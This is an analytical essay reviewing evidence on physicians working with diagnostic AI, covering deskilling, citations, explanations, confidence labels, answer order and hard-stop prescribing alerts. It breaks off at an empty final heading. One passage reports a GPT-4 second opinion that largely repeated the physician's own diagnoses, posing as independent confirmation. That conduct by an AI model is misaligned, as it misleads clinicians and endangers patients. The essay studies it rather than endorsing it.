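Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but it isn't needed to explain the pattern. Someone who is right less often than the AI can correct fewer of its mistakes and has more chances to replace its right answers with wrong ones, even if she judges just as well when to trust it.

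Most of these experiments were not medical. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. More recently, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They did relatively well when they divided the work, though the researchers caution that other differences between the experiments could explain this.

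People may also need practice with a particular tool. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) makes this argument about the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed in 2024. The argument would fit the results from Leeds, where surgeons became more accurate while researchers were telling them how often they and the computer had been right.

In 2025, Liu and colleagues combined 52 medical studies. According to a summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. They did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. Clinicians using AI may match AI alone without outperforming it, so this review gives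 weaker grounds for removing clinicians than the 106 experiments do.

The reviews don't rule out better ways to combine people and machines. In a study using written cases, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that humans and AI make different kinds of diagnostic errors, and that groups of several humans and several AIs were the most accurate (Max Planck Society, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*). Assembling such a group for every patient would be expensive, and it is quite different from asking one busy physician to approve an AI's plan.

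### Emergency cases in which AI worked alone

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced physicians on the records of 79 patients from a Boston emergency department, using the information available at three stages of each patient's care. Two other physicians judged the diagnoses without being told who had made them, and usually could not guess. The table shows how often each list of diagnoses included the right one or something very close.

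| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Seen by emergency physician | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The version that *Science* published in April 2026 covered 76 patients and had similar results. At triage, o1 was right in 67.1% of cases and the two physicians were right in 50.0% and 55.3%, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

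The AI's lead was largest when the least information was available. By the time patients were admitted, it was ahead of the better physician by only three patients out of 79. The physicians worked from the written record, so they could not use what they might have noticed at the bedside. The researchers point out that emergency physicians often care less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs treatment now and who can go home.

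No physician reviewed o1's answers in this experiment, so it did not test whether such a review would have helped or harmed. But the paper also gives earlier results for GPT-4 that are relevant to this question.

| Median score | GPT-4 alone | Physicians with GPT-4 | Physicians without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six diagnostic vignettes | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Five treatment vignettes | 42% | 41% | 34% |

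On the diagnostic vignettes, physicians with GPT-4 did barely better than physicians without it and far worse than GPT-4 alone. They may have rejected its advice, or they may have asked it poor questions, since the researchers wrote the prompt when GPT-4 worked alone. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of different workflows for physicians and AI, also suggests that poor collaboration may be limiting the use of diagnostic AI. On the treatment vignettes, however, physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, though GPT-4's own score was low enough that physicians had little room to reduce it. The newer o1-preview scored 86% on the same treatment vignettes.

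### The case for taking the physician out

In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians at a task, having physicians correct its errors will probably make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

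Two of the four have a financial interest in this. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online company that treats patients with AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel is a bioethicist who once advised the White House on health policy.

The essay first argues that AI already outperforms physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians judged that Google's AMIE, an AI that interviews patients, drew out the patient's complaint well in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of them. In a trial with real patients, an AI adjusted insulin doses by voice for people with type 2 diabetes. They reached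 the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

These comparisons support the claim that AI can be better than physicians, but not the claim that physician review makes AI worse, because none of them included a physician who reviewed the AI's advice. For the second claim, the essay relies on the 106 experiments, the review of 52 clinical studies and the 92% against 76% result for GPT-4. It also cites chess, where by 2017 programs alone had overtaken the best teams of people and programs. Chess differs from medicine, though, because a chess program has complete information about the board, whereas a medical AI may have no record that the patient has stopped taking a drug.

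Emanuel and colleagues suggest that review would do harm because of algorithm aversion and deskilling. They say algorithm aversion appeared in about 75% of studies on the subject and was strongest among highly trained experts.

The same physician can show algorithm aversion and still follow wrong advice. She might reject a correct warning because it contradicts her experience, yet accept a wrong answer about a disease she rarely sees. Physicians can also dislike a machine's advice without rejecting it, as the radiologists did in Gaube and colleagues' experiment. The surgeons who updated their risk estimates but not their decisions showed that an unchanged plan isn't always a sign of aversion.

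The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. It acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations, that some recent studies found physicians as good as AI or better, and that LLMs can still behave unpredictably. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), it also sets aside an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable if the question is what AI can do now, but most of the 106 experiments the essay uses as evidence are older still, and its GPT-4 result also comes from a model that has since been replaced.

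### What happened with real patients

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the essay's main claim outside a simulation. It covers 461 visits to an online urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. An AI questioned each patient by structured chat and made recommendations. A physician who could see those recommendations then made the final decision.

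Expert reviewers later rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%, according to epocrates. The AI's recommendations were better in 20.8% of visits, the physicians' decisions were better in 11.3%, and the two were equally good in the rest. By these ratings, following the AI every time would have led to better decisions in about 96 visits and worse ones in about 52.

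Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite this study as evidence that physicians made worse recommendations even with the AI's advice available. But Zeltzer and colleagues did not know whether the physicians had looked at the advice, so in some of the 96 cases they may not have read it rather than rejected it. K Health, whose AI the clinic used, funded the study. The reviewers rated the quality of decisions but did not measure whether patients recovered. The AI offered recommendations only when its confidence was high enough, which left out the cases where a physician might have been most useful.

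The 52 visits in which the physician did better are a reason to look for a policy between always following the AI and always letting the physician decide. If those visits shared a feature that the clinic could recognise beforehand, it could send similar patients to a physician and let the AI handle more of the others.

### Patients who don't present themselves as vignettes

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to stay in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. Patients' preferences matter, but they don't show which kind of care is safer. Whyte's more useful objections, as reported in TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, are that many of the essay's studies were simulations and that most patients struggle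 to communicate effectively with LLMs.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UCSF, agrees that AI will often beat physicians when someone gives it well-chosen facts. But patients often don't know which details matter. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), his exchange with Emanuel and Baker-Butler, he cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed far less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received the written vignette.

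Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople in that study were describing someone else's symptoms. One described "the worst headache of their life" as a bad headache, which a real patient would have been less likely to do. They add that AMIE was better than physicians at drawing out symptoms and medical history. But AMIE's patients were actors, and an actor who has studied a case may give clearer answers than a patient who is frightened and ill. The Cedars-Sinai patients were real, but their problems were suited to an online clinic.

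Wachter also thinks that however good AI becomes, patients will still value some of what physicians do, such as helping someone absorb a grave prognosis. A physician could do that without the power to overrule the AI's diagnosis, so this is a better argument for keeping physicians than for letting them make every decision.

Sumant Ranji, a co-author of the NOHARM study, raises a different objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, which is that doing better on a measurable step of care doesn't always help the patient. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an LLM assistant improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. That trial tested AI only as an assistant, so Emanuel and colleagues could answer that clinicians may have failed to make good use of its advice. Only a trial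 that also tested AI working alone could show whether this happened.

Surgery also limits the argument, because the essay accepts that current robots cannot operate, deliver babies or do colonoscopies by themselves. Brodeur told Digital Health Insights in *AI vs. physicians* (2026) that surgeons will use AI differently from other doctors, and that his team was not claiming AI was ready to replace physicians.

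A hospital could, in principle, let software decide whether to operate and have a surgeon perform the operation. But the software would often rely on information from the surgeon, as the Leeds program relied on junior doctors' examinations. The surgeon may also find something during the operation that no scan had shown.

### Can clinicians lose the ability to check?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. From then on, endoscopists used the AI or worked without it depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

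The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is large enough to matter, and each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study did not randomly assign endoscopists to use AI or go without it, so something else may have changed at the same time. The patients before and after were different people, and adjusting for age and sex can't remove every difference. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Endoscopists who were working faster or more tired might have missed more adenomas even without ever using the AI.

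Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The endoscopists may have come to rely on the program to point out polyps, and searched less carefully when it was off. That would still harm patients, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A better test would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then have them all work without it for long enough to see whether any gap closed.

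If deskilling is real, it weakens a physician's review even if she treats the tool's advice as before. Take the physician who was right in 75 cases out of 100 while the tool was right in 90. With a resistance rate of 65% and an adoption rate of 85%, she and the tool together get slightly more than 90 right, so her review helps a little. Suppose that years of relying on the tool reduce her own accuracy to 70, leaving 3 cases that only she gets right and 23 that only the tool gets right. With the same two rates, the combined figure falls to 88.5, below the tool's 90, so her review does more harm than good.

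Deskilling makes a physician less likely to know the right answer. Her resistance rate might also fall, because people who monitor reliable systems become less vigilant, according to AHRQ, and a less vigilant physician is less likely to use the right answer when she knows it.

The hospital might not notice either change, because the tool would still be right in 90 cases and most final answers would still be correct. The loss would be obvious only when the tool was unavailable or started to fail. Occasionally asking physicians to judge cases before they see the tool's answer would reveal the problem earlier and give them some practice working without it.

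## Can better presentation help physicians tell good advice from bad?

Software designers have tried several ways to help physicians use advice more selectively. They can show the sources behind an answer, explain the reasoning, label the answer with a level of confidence, or hide it until the physician has recorded her own.

An ideal design would raise both the adoption rate for correct advice and the resistance rate to wrong advice. Making every answer sound more authoritative would probably raise adoption and lower resistance, while a warning on every answer would do the opposite. Improving both requires information that differs between right and wrong answers. Suppose a label turns red on 75% of the tool's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and these rates hold when a physician disagrees with the tool. If she rejected the red answers and followed the rest, her adoption rate would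 be 90% and her resistance rate 75%.

### Sources that seem to support the answer

Tools such as OpenEvidence cite sources so physicians can check the answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* examined how physicians respond to citations from CORA, an LLM that searches medical texts before answering and shows the passages it used.

The 46 participants all worked in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

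Accuracy across the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. Only one physician did worse with CORA than without it. Physicians' responses to CORA's advice depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported it.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
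|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The resistance rates come from only 48 decisions, so they are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% for answers that seemed supported and 79% to 100% for the others. The gap is still too wide to be explained by the small sample alone.

Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. CORA's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a cited passage supported it, compared with 65.8% when they did not. A citation that seems supportive is therefore a useful sign that the answer is right, but it makes the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

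A cited passage can cover the right disease and drug without showing that the tool's answer is correct. For the patient on warfarin, a tool might recommend a particular dose of clotting factor concentrate and cite a guideline that recommends the concentrate but gives no dose. A surgeon who glanced at the guideline could easily think she had checked the dose.

The association between citations and resistance may not be entirely causal. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who knew the answer was wrong might have read its citations more sceptically than those who were unsure. The researchers told participants to judge the citations separately from the answer and repeated this above every rating, but people may not be able to do so completely.

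Every answer also came with citations, so the study can't show whether physicians would have done better or worse without them. The researchers propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, contradict it, or only match its topic, or with no passage at all. They also suggest testing software that warns when its search found little, or that distinguishes sources that prove the answer from those that only cover the same subject.

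The study may understate the problem because participants had to rate every passage before they could continue, whereas a surgeon on call can see that an answer has three references and never open them. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, and a respected name could make a weak citation more persuasive.

### Explanations and bare predictions

An explanation gives the physician some reasoning to check. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of explaining an AI's diagnosis to 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

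Each physician tried to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other groups also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar photographs, or an explanation written by an LLM. On average, the AI was right about nine or ten of the 12.

Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The bare prediction raised accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with the LLM's explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that adding explanations improved accuracy, but it doesn't show that they reduced it.

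The LLM's explanations did seem to help physicians judge their own answers, since their confidence matched their accuracy more closely with the explanations than without AI. This could be useful if it led physicians who were unsure to ask a dermatologist.

Xu and colleagues also report that wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, and describe them as resilient. But a wrong prediction could lower accuracy only on photographs the physicians would have answered correctly without help. The AI was wrong about roughly 380 of the photographs they saw. If they would have answered 11.5% of those correctly on their own, they had about 44 correct answers to lose, or 11 for each way of presenting the prediction. That is too few to show that one format protects physicians better than another.

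The researchers also asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The participants' initial accuracy was about 70%, which left more room for wrong advice to lower it.

| What the public saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction with LLM explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

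For laypeople, the explanation made both correct and incorrect predictions more persuasive. Physicians may respond differently, especially on questions they know well.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard answer, which gave little or no explanation.

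Better explanations may not account for all of the 7.2 points, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed some of its diagnoses. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases with the step-by-step explanation and 15 with the standard answer. Radiologists who simply copied GPT-4 would have gained that one case, or five points, without learning anything from the explanation. A better test would keep the diagnosis the same and change only the text around it.

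*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) offers evidence from outside medicine that explanations can help people respond better to both good and bad advice. People answered questions from the US law school admission test with an AI's help. When they saw only its prediction, they agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and recovered from 27.5% of its wrong ones. With LLM explanations, the figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Agreement is a looser measure than the adoption rate because it includes questions that people would have got right anyway.

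The law school questions may have suited explanations unusually well. Everything needed to answer them is usually on the page, so a careful reader can find the step where an argument fails. A physician who reads that a rash has "an irregular border" must still decide whether it does, and the explanation may influence what she sees. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, even images that showed the AI relying on the wrong part of an X-ray did little to help.

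People can also use flaws in an explanation as a warning. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), another study outside medicine, found that explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce reliance on wrong answers. This suggests that an LLM could become harder to use safely if its explanations got smoother but its answers didn't get more accurate.

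### Labels that say how confident to be

A confidence label is quicker to read than an explanation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians with LLM training. In the same team's earlier trial, physicians with similar training scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

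The physicians assessed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also received a "nudge", a prompt meant to influence their behaviour without restricting their choices. It showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. Three LLMs from different families rated each recommendation, and the software averaged their ratings.

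According to Syfrah's *NCT07328815* (2026), a copy of the trial's registry entry, the light was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy was 90% and the three LLMs rated an answer at 95%, 80% and 65%, the average of 80% would turn the light red. If the rating was reliable, the answer would still have an 80% chance of being right. A red light should therefore prompt a physician to check the answer. Rejecting it automatically could lower her adoption rate.

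Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that changing how an LLM's advice is presented can improve decisions when some of the advice is wrong. However, the published result combines all six vignettes, three of which had faulty recommendations. If the nudge helped only with those three, it raised scores on them by about 15 points. A gain of 20 points on the faulty ones and a loss of 5 on the others would produce almost the same average. In that case, physicians would have rejected more of the wrong advice but also some of the right advice.

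The planted errors may also have made the lights look more reliable than they would be in a hospital. Other LLMs have a good chance of spotting a mistake that a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but if ChatGPT makes a mistake because a case is misleading, the case may mislead the other models too, and all three could approve the wrong answer. A test using ChatGPT's own errors would show how often the lights miss them.

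Surgeons have tested confidence labels on operative video. In *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, researchers randomly assigned 70 clinicians with experience of pituitary surgery to a basic or an enhanced version of an AI tool, and 64 finished. The AI outlined the sella, the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland. Surgeons reach the gland through the nose and must avoid nearby nerves and blood vessels.

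The enhanced version labelled how reliable each outline was and gave some background on the model. Participants drew the sella on six clips, first alone and then with the AI. The researchers compared each drawing with the correct outline using the Dice score:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \times \text{area inside both outlines}}{\text{area of the drawing} + \text{area of the correct outline}}$$

If both outlines cover 100 pixels and share 80 of them, the score is 160/200, or 0.8. A perfect match scores 1.

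On the clips where the AI did best, both groups gave it a median trust rating of 5 out of 7. On those where it did worst, the rating was 3.00 with the enhanced version and 3.67 with the basic one. The labels seem to have made clinicians warier of poor outlines without reducing their trust in the best ones. But the two groups' drawings did not differ significantly in accuracy on either set of clips.

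Lower trust may have had too little effect on what participants drew, as with the radiologists who rated supposed AI advice as poor but followed it anyway. The participants may also have been able to see for themselves that an outline was wrong.

When the AI was inaccurate, the enhanced group's drawings were more consistent than the basic group's. The middle half of Dice scores spanned 0.07 in the enhanced group and 0.21 in the basic group. This could matter in an operation, where one badly misplaced outline may be more dangerous than several slightly inaccurate ones. But the researchers tested drawings on recorded video, so they could not tell whether the labels would have changed where a surgeon cut.

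### Should the physician answer first?

Software can also change when advice appears. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned 70 US physicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's, point out where they disagreed and discuss the case. Almost all the physicians specialised in internal medicine, and each worked through up to six written cases.

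Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who saw it second scored 75% with only conventional resources and 82% after seeing it. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better (1.1 to 16).

This is evidence against always making physicians answer first, but the setting favoured deferring to the AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. The researchers did not separately report how physicians did when the AI was wrong. In the group that answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after physicians read the AI's advice.

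The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it looked, because physicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case and the AI tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had answered first. A surgeon who tells an LLM that she suspects appendicitis may therefore mistake its repetition of her opinion for independent confirmation.

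The software could avoid this by generating its answer from the case alone and keeping it hidden until the surgeon had recorded hers, so that neither answer could influence the other. It could then show both and ask her to explain any disagreement, or suggest that she call a colleague.

Xu and colleagues also compared physicians who saw the AI's prediction before answering with physicians who answered first. The two groups were about equally accurate, but more of those who saw the prediction first were "deferential", which the researchers defined as giving right answers only when the AI was right. The increase was largest with LLM explanations, at 19 percentage points.

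A physician can meet that definition without deferring to anyone, by failing to recognise the few conditions the AI got wrong. Random assignment should have spread such physicians fairly evenly between the two orders, so the comparison is still informative. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of order and explanation, leaving about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 percentage points amounts to three or four people.

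The case for recording an answer first therefore rests partly on reasoning. Committing to an answer gives the surgeon something to compare with the tool's, keeps her in practice, and gives the hospital the record it needs to calculate both rates. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a similar proposal from Xu and colleagues' study, that the user give a hypothesis before the AI points out other conditions to consider.

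Asking surgeons to answer first also has drawbacks. A surgeon who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up, which would lower her adoption rate. Recording the answer also takes time, though perhaps not much. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI answered first, a difference that could be due to chance.

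Answering before seeing the software's answer makes more sense for a diagnosis than for a simple lookup. If a surgeon doesn't know the dose of vitamin K that reverses warfarin, guessing first gives her little protection against a wrong answer from the software and could make her doubt a right one. She would do better to check the dose in the source.

### What mattered across 45 studies

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of how clinicians use AI advice, each with at least 30 participants. The most consistent influences were whether the advice was right and what clinicians already thought of AI. Wrong advice lowered performance in nine of the ten studies the review counted for this question. Clinicians' prior attitudes towards AI predicted how readily they accepted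 its advice in ten of 11 studies.

More experienced clinicians generally trusted AI less and were less likely to follow wrong advice, but they had less to gain from right advice. AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two.

Explanations did not reliably improve performance. Of 13 studies that measured their effect, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more damaging.

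Jackson and colleagues found much less research on other aspects of presentation. Only two studies tested displays of the AI's certainty. In one of them, the display improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain, which is a reason to be careful about displaying high certainty. The only study of order favoured showing the AI's advice first. Another study found that clinicians agreed with AI more often when it told them what to do than when it described the situation neutrally, so a hospital could change how often staff follow a tool by rewording its messages.

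The researchers recommend aiming for "appropriate trust", in which clinicians accept advice only when it deserves to be accepted, rather than trying to increase trust in general. Experienced clinicians are more cautious, which partly fits this aim because they need less help. But individual clinicians often could not tell which recommendations were wrong.

Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, only three used LLMs, and only one followed how clinicians' use of AI changed over time. None tested whether feedback on their own performance, which the Leeds surgeons received, would help clinicians use AI better.

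## What happens when software can block an order or act alone?

Prescribing alerts interrupt clinicians many times a day, and clinicians dismiss most of them. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction warnings (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

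Dismissing a warning can be the right decision, as it was for the surgeon who kept her single dose of metronidazole. Across the studies in the review, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%. If clinicians dismiss 80 of every 100 alerts, anywhere from about three to more than seventy of those dismissals could be mistakes, so the dismissal rate alone is a poor measure of danger to patients. The reasons clinicians enter don't help much either. "Will monitor" was among the most common, and it could describe a real plan to test the patient's blood more often or just be the quickest way to clear the screen. Only five of the 44 studies looked at clinical outcomes.

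Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many that don't matter. A doctor who has found 99 warnings in a row irrelevant has some reason to expect the same of the next one. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms make dismissal a habit, so clinicians also miss the alerts that could prevent harm. It notes that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%.

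*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that Sanford Health, a US health system, switched off some drug alerts in its surgical areas in April 2023. The alerts used a patient's genetic test to warn that the patient's genes affect how the body handles certain painkillers, such as ibuprofen. Each alert removed the drug by default and offered naproxen instead, so accepting it took little effort. Sanford stopped the alerts in surgical areas because of concern about alert fatigue and because orders for these drugs last only a short time there.

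### A block that changed prescribing and delayed treatment

If doctors ignore an important warning, a hospital might block the order instead. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial that began in August 2006 and was published in 2010. They chose the combination of warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Bactrim), which slows the body's breakdown of warfarin, so a patient on a previously safe dose can start to bleed. Strom told Penn Medicine, the university's health system, that this was "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter."

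The trial randomised 1,981 clinicians, most of them resident physicians. In one group, anyone who ordered the second drug saw a message that the order could not go through. According to Strom and Schinnar (2011) in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, the clinician could get past this block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. The researchers called the alert a "nearly" hard stop because the second option needed nobody else's agreement. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician to warn about bleeding, which was already the hospital's practice.

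| | Block | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Times an order triggered the alert, or would have | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block. The ten-minute limit may have made the block look more effective than it was, because a pharmacist's call that came after twenty minutes and changed the doctor's mind might not have counted as a success. The block worked best in its first three months and then became steadily less effective, though the two groups still differed at the end.

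In monthly checks, the researchers found four patients in the group with the block who had gone without a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. The university's ethics board then stopped the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the control group would be wrong.

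Although the trial included almost 2,000 clinicians, the alerts in that group concerned only 52 patients. Four of them, or about one in 13, missed or waited for a treatment they needed. Those four patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused.

The rule was right for most patients because most people on warfarin can take a different antibiotic. But someone with HIV might need trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia and warfarin to treat a clot in the leg. A doctor can reduce the danger of giving both by lowering the warfarin dose and checking the INR more often. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still received both drugs after the trial, sometimes for good reason.

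The software could detect the two drugs but not why a patient needed them. Its one exception covered a single reason, and clinicians used it for only seven alerts. The message also poorly suited clinicians ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic. Its instruction was to stop the antibiotic, and it offered the pharmacy's help only when the antibiotic was urgently needed. That wording may have contributed to the two delays in warfarin.

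Whether the block did more harm than good is still unknown, because the researchers did not count the bleeds it prevented. Suppose it kept 25 patients from taking both drugs, and one in ten of them would otherwise have bled seriously. It would then have prevented two or three serious bleeds and caused four delays, none of which led to detectable injury. The board could see the delays but not the prevented bleeds, so it may have stopped a useful block. Stopping the trial was still reasonable because patients were missing treatment. The hospitals went back to relying on the pharmacist's call.

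### Does it help to make clinicians answer a warning?

Strom's team also tested a gentler alert. Painkillers such as ibuprofen, known as NSAIDs, can cause stomach bleeding, which is more dangerous in someone on warfarin. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010), Strom, Schinnar and colleagues assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a custom alert that they had to answer or a commercial alert that only displayed a message.

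Clinicians withheld the drug after 25% of the custom alerts (114 of 464) and 28% of the passive ones (154 of 560). The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16), so the custom alert could have been somewhat better or considerably worse than the passive one. There was no sign that requiring a response helped.

The block on the antibiotic had a much larger effect, but blocking may not explain all of the difference between the two trials. They involved different drugs and different control groups. Doctors may also have thought a few days of ibuprofen less dangerous than the antibiotic.

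The 2025 review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* notes that interruptive alerts are the only kind with support from randomised trials. However, the NSAID trial suggests that not every interruption will work.

The best summary of hard stops is the 2018 review by Powers and colleagues, which covered 32 studies. Only four of them compared hard stops with soft stops, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. Hard stops did better in three, and the two did equally well in the fourth, which concerned reminders to renew orders for restraining patients. No study compared how often each kind of alert led to harm, so the evidence favoring hard stops mostly shows that they change what clinicians do.

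Some of the other studies did measure patients' health. The most relevant to surgery found fewer blood clots in trauma patients after hospitals introduced hard stops. But clinicians also found ways around the hard stops. In one hospital, a hard stop required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template. They avoided the template, and the purpose appeared in the records no more often than before. In another study, the researchers suspected that clinicians were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. Many doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even if that left contradictions in the record.

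False entries are worse than ignored warnings in one respect, because they stay in the patient's record. The next clinician, or any software that reads the record, may act on them.

### When is a block defensible?

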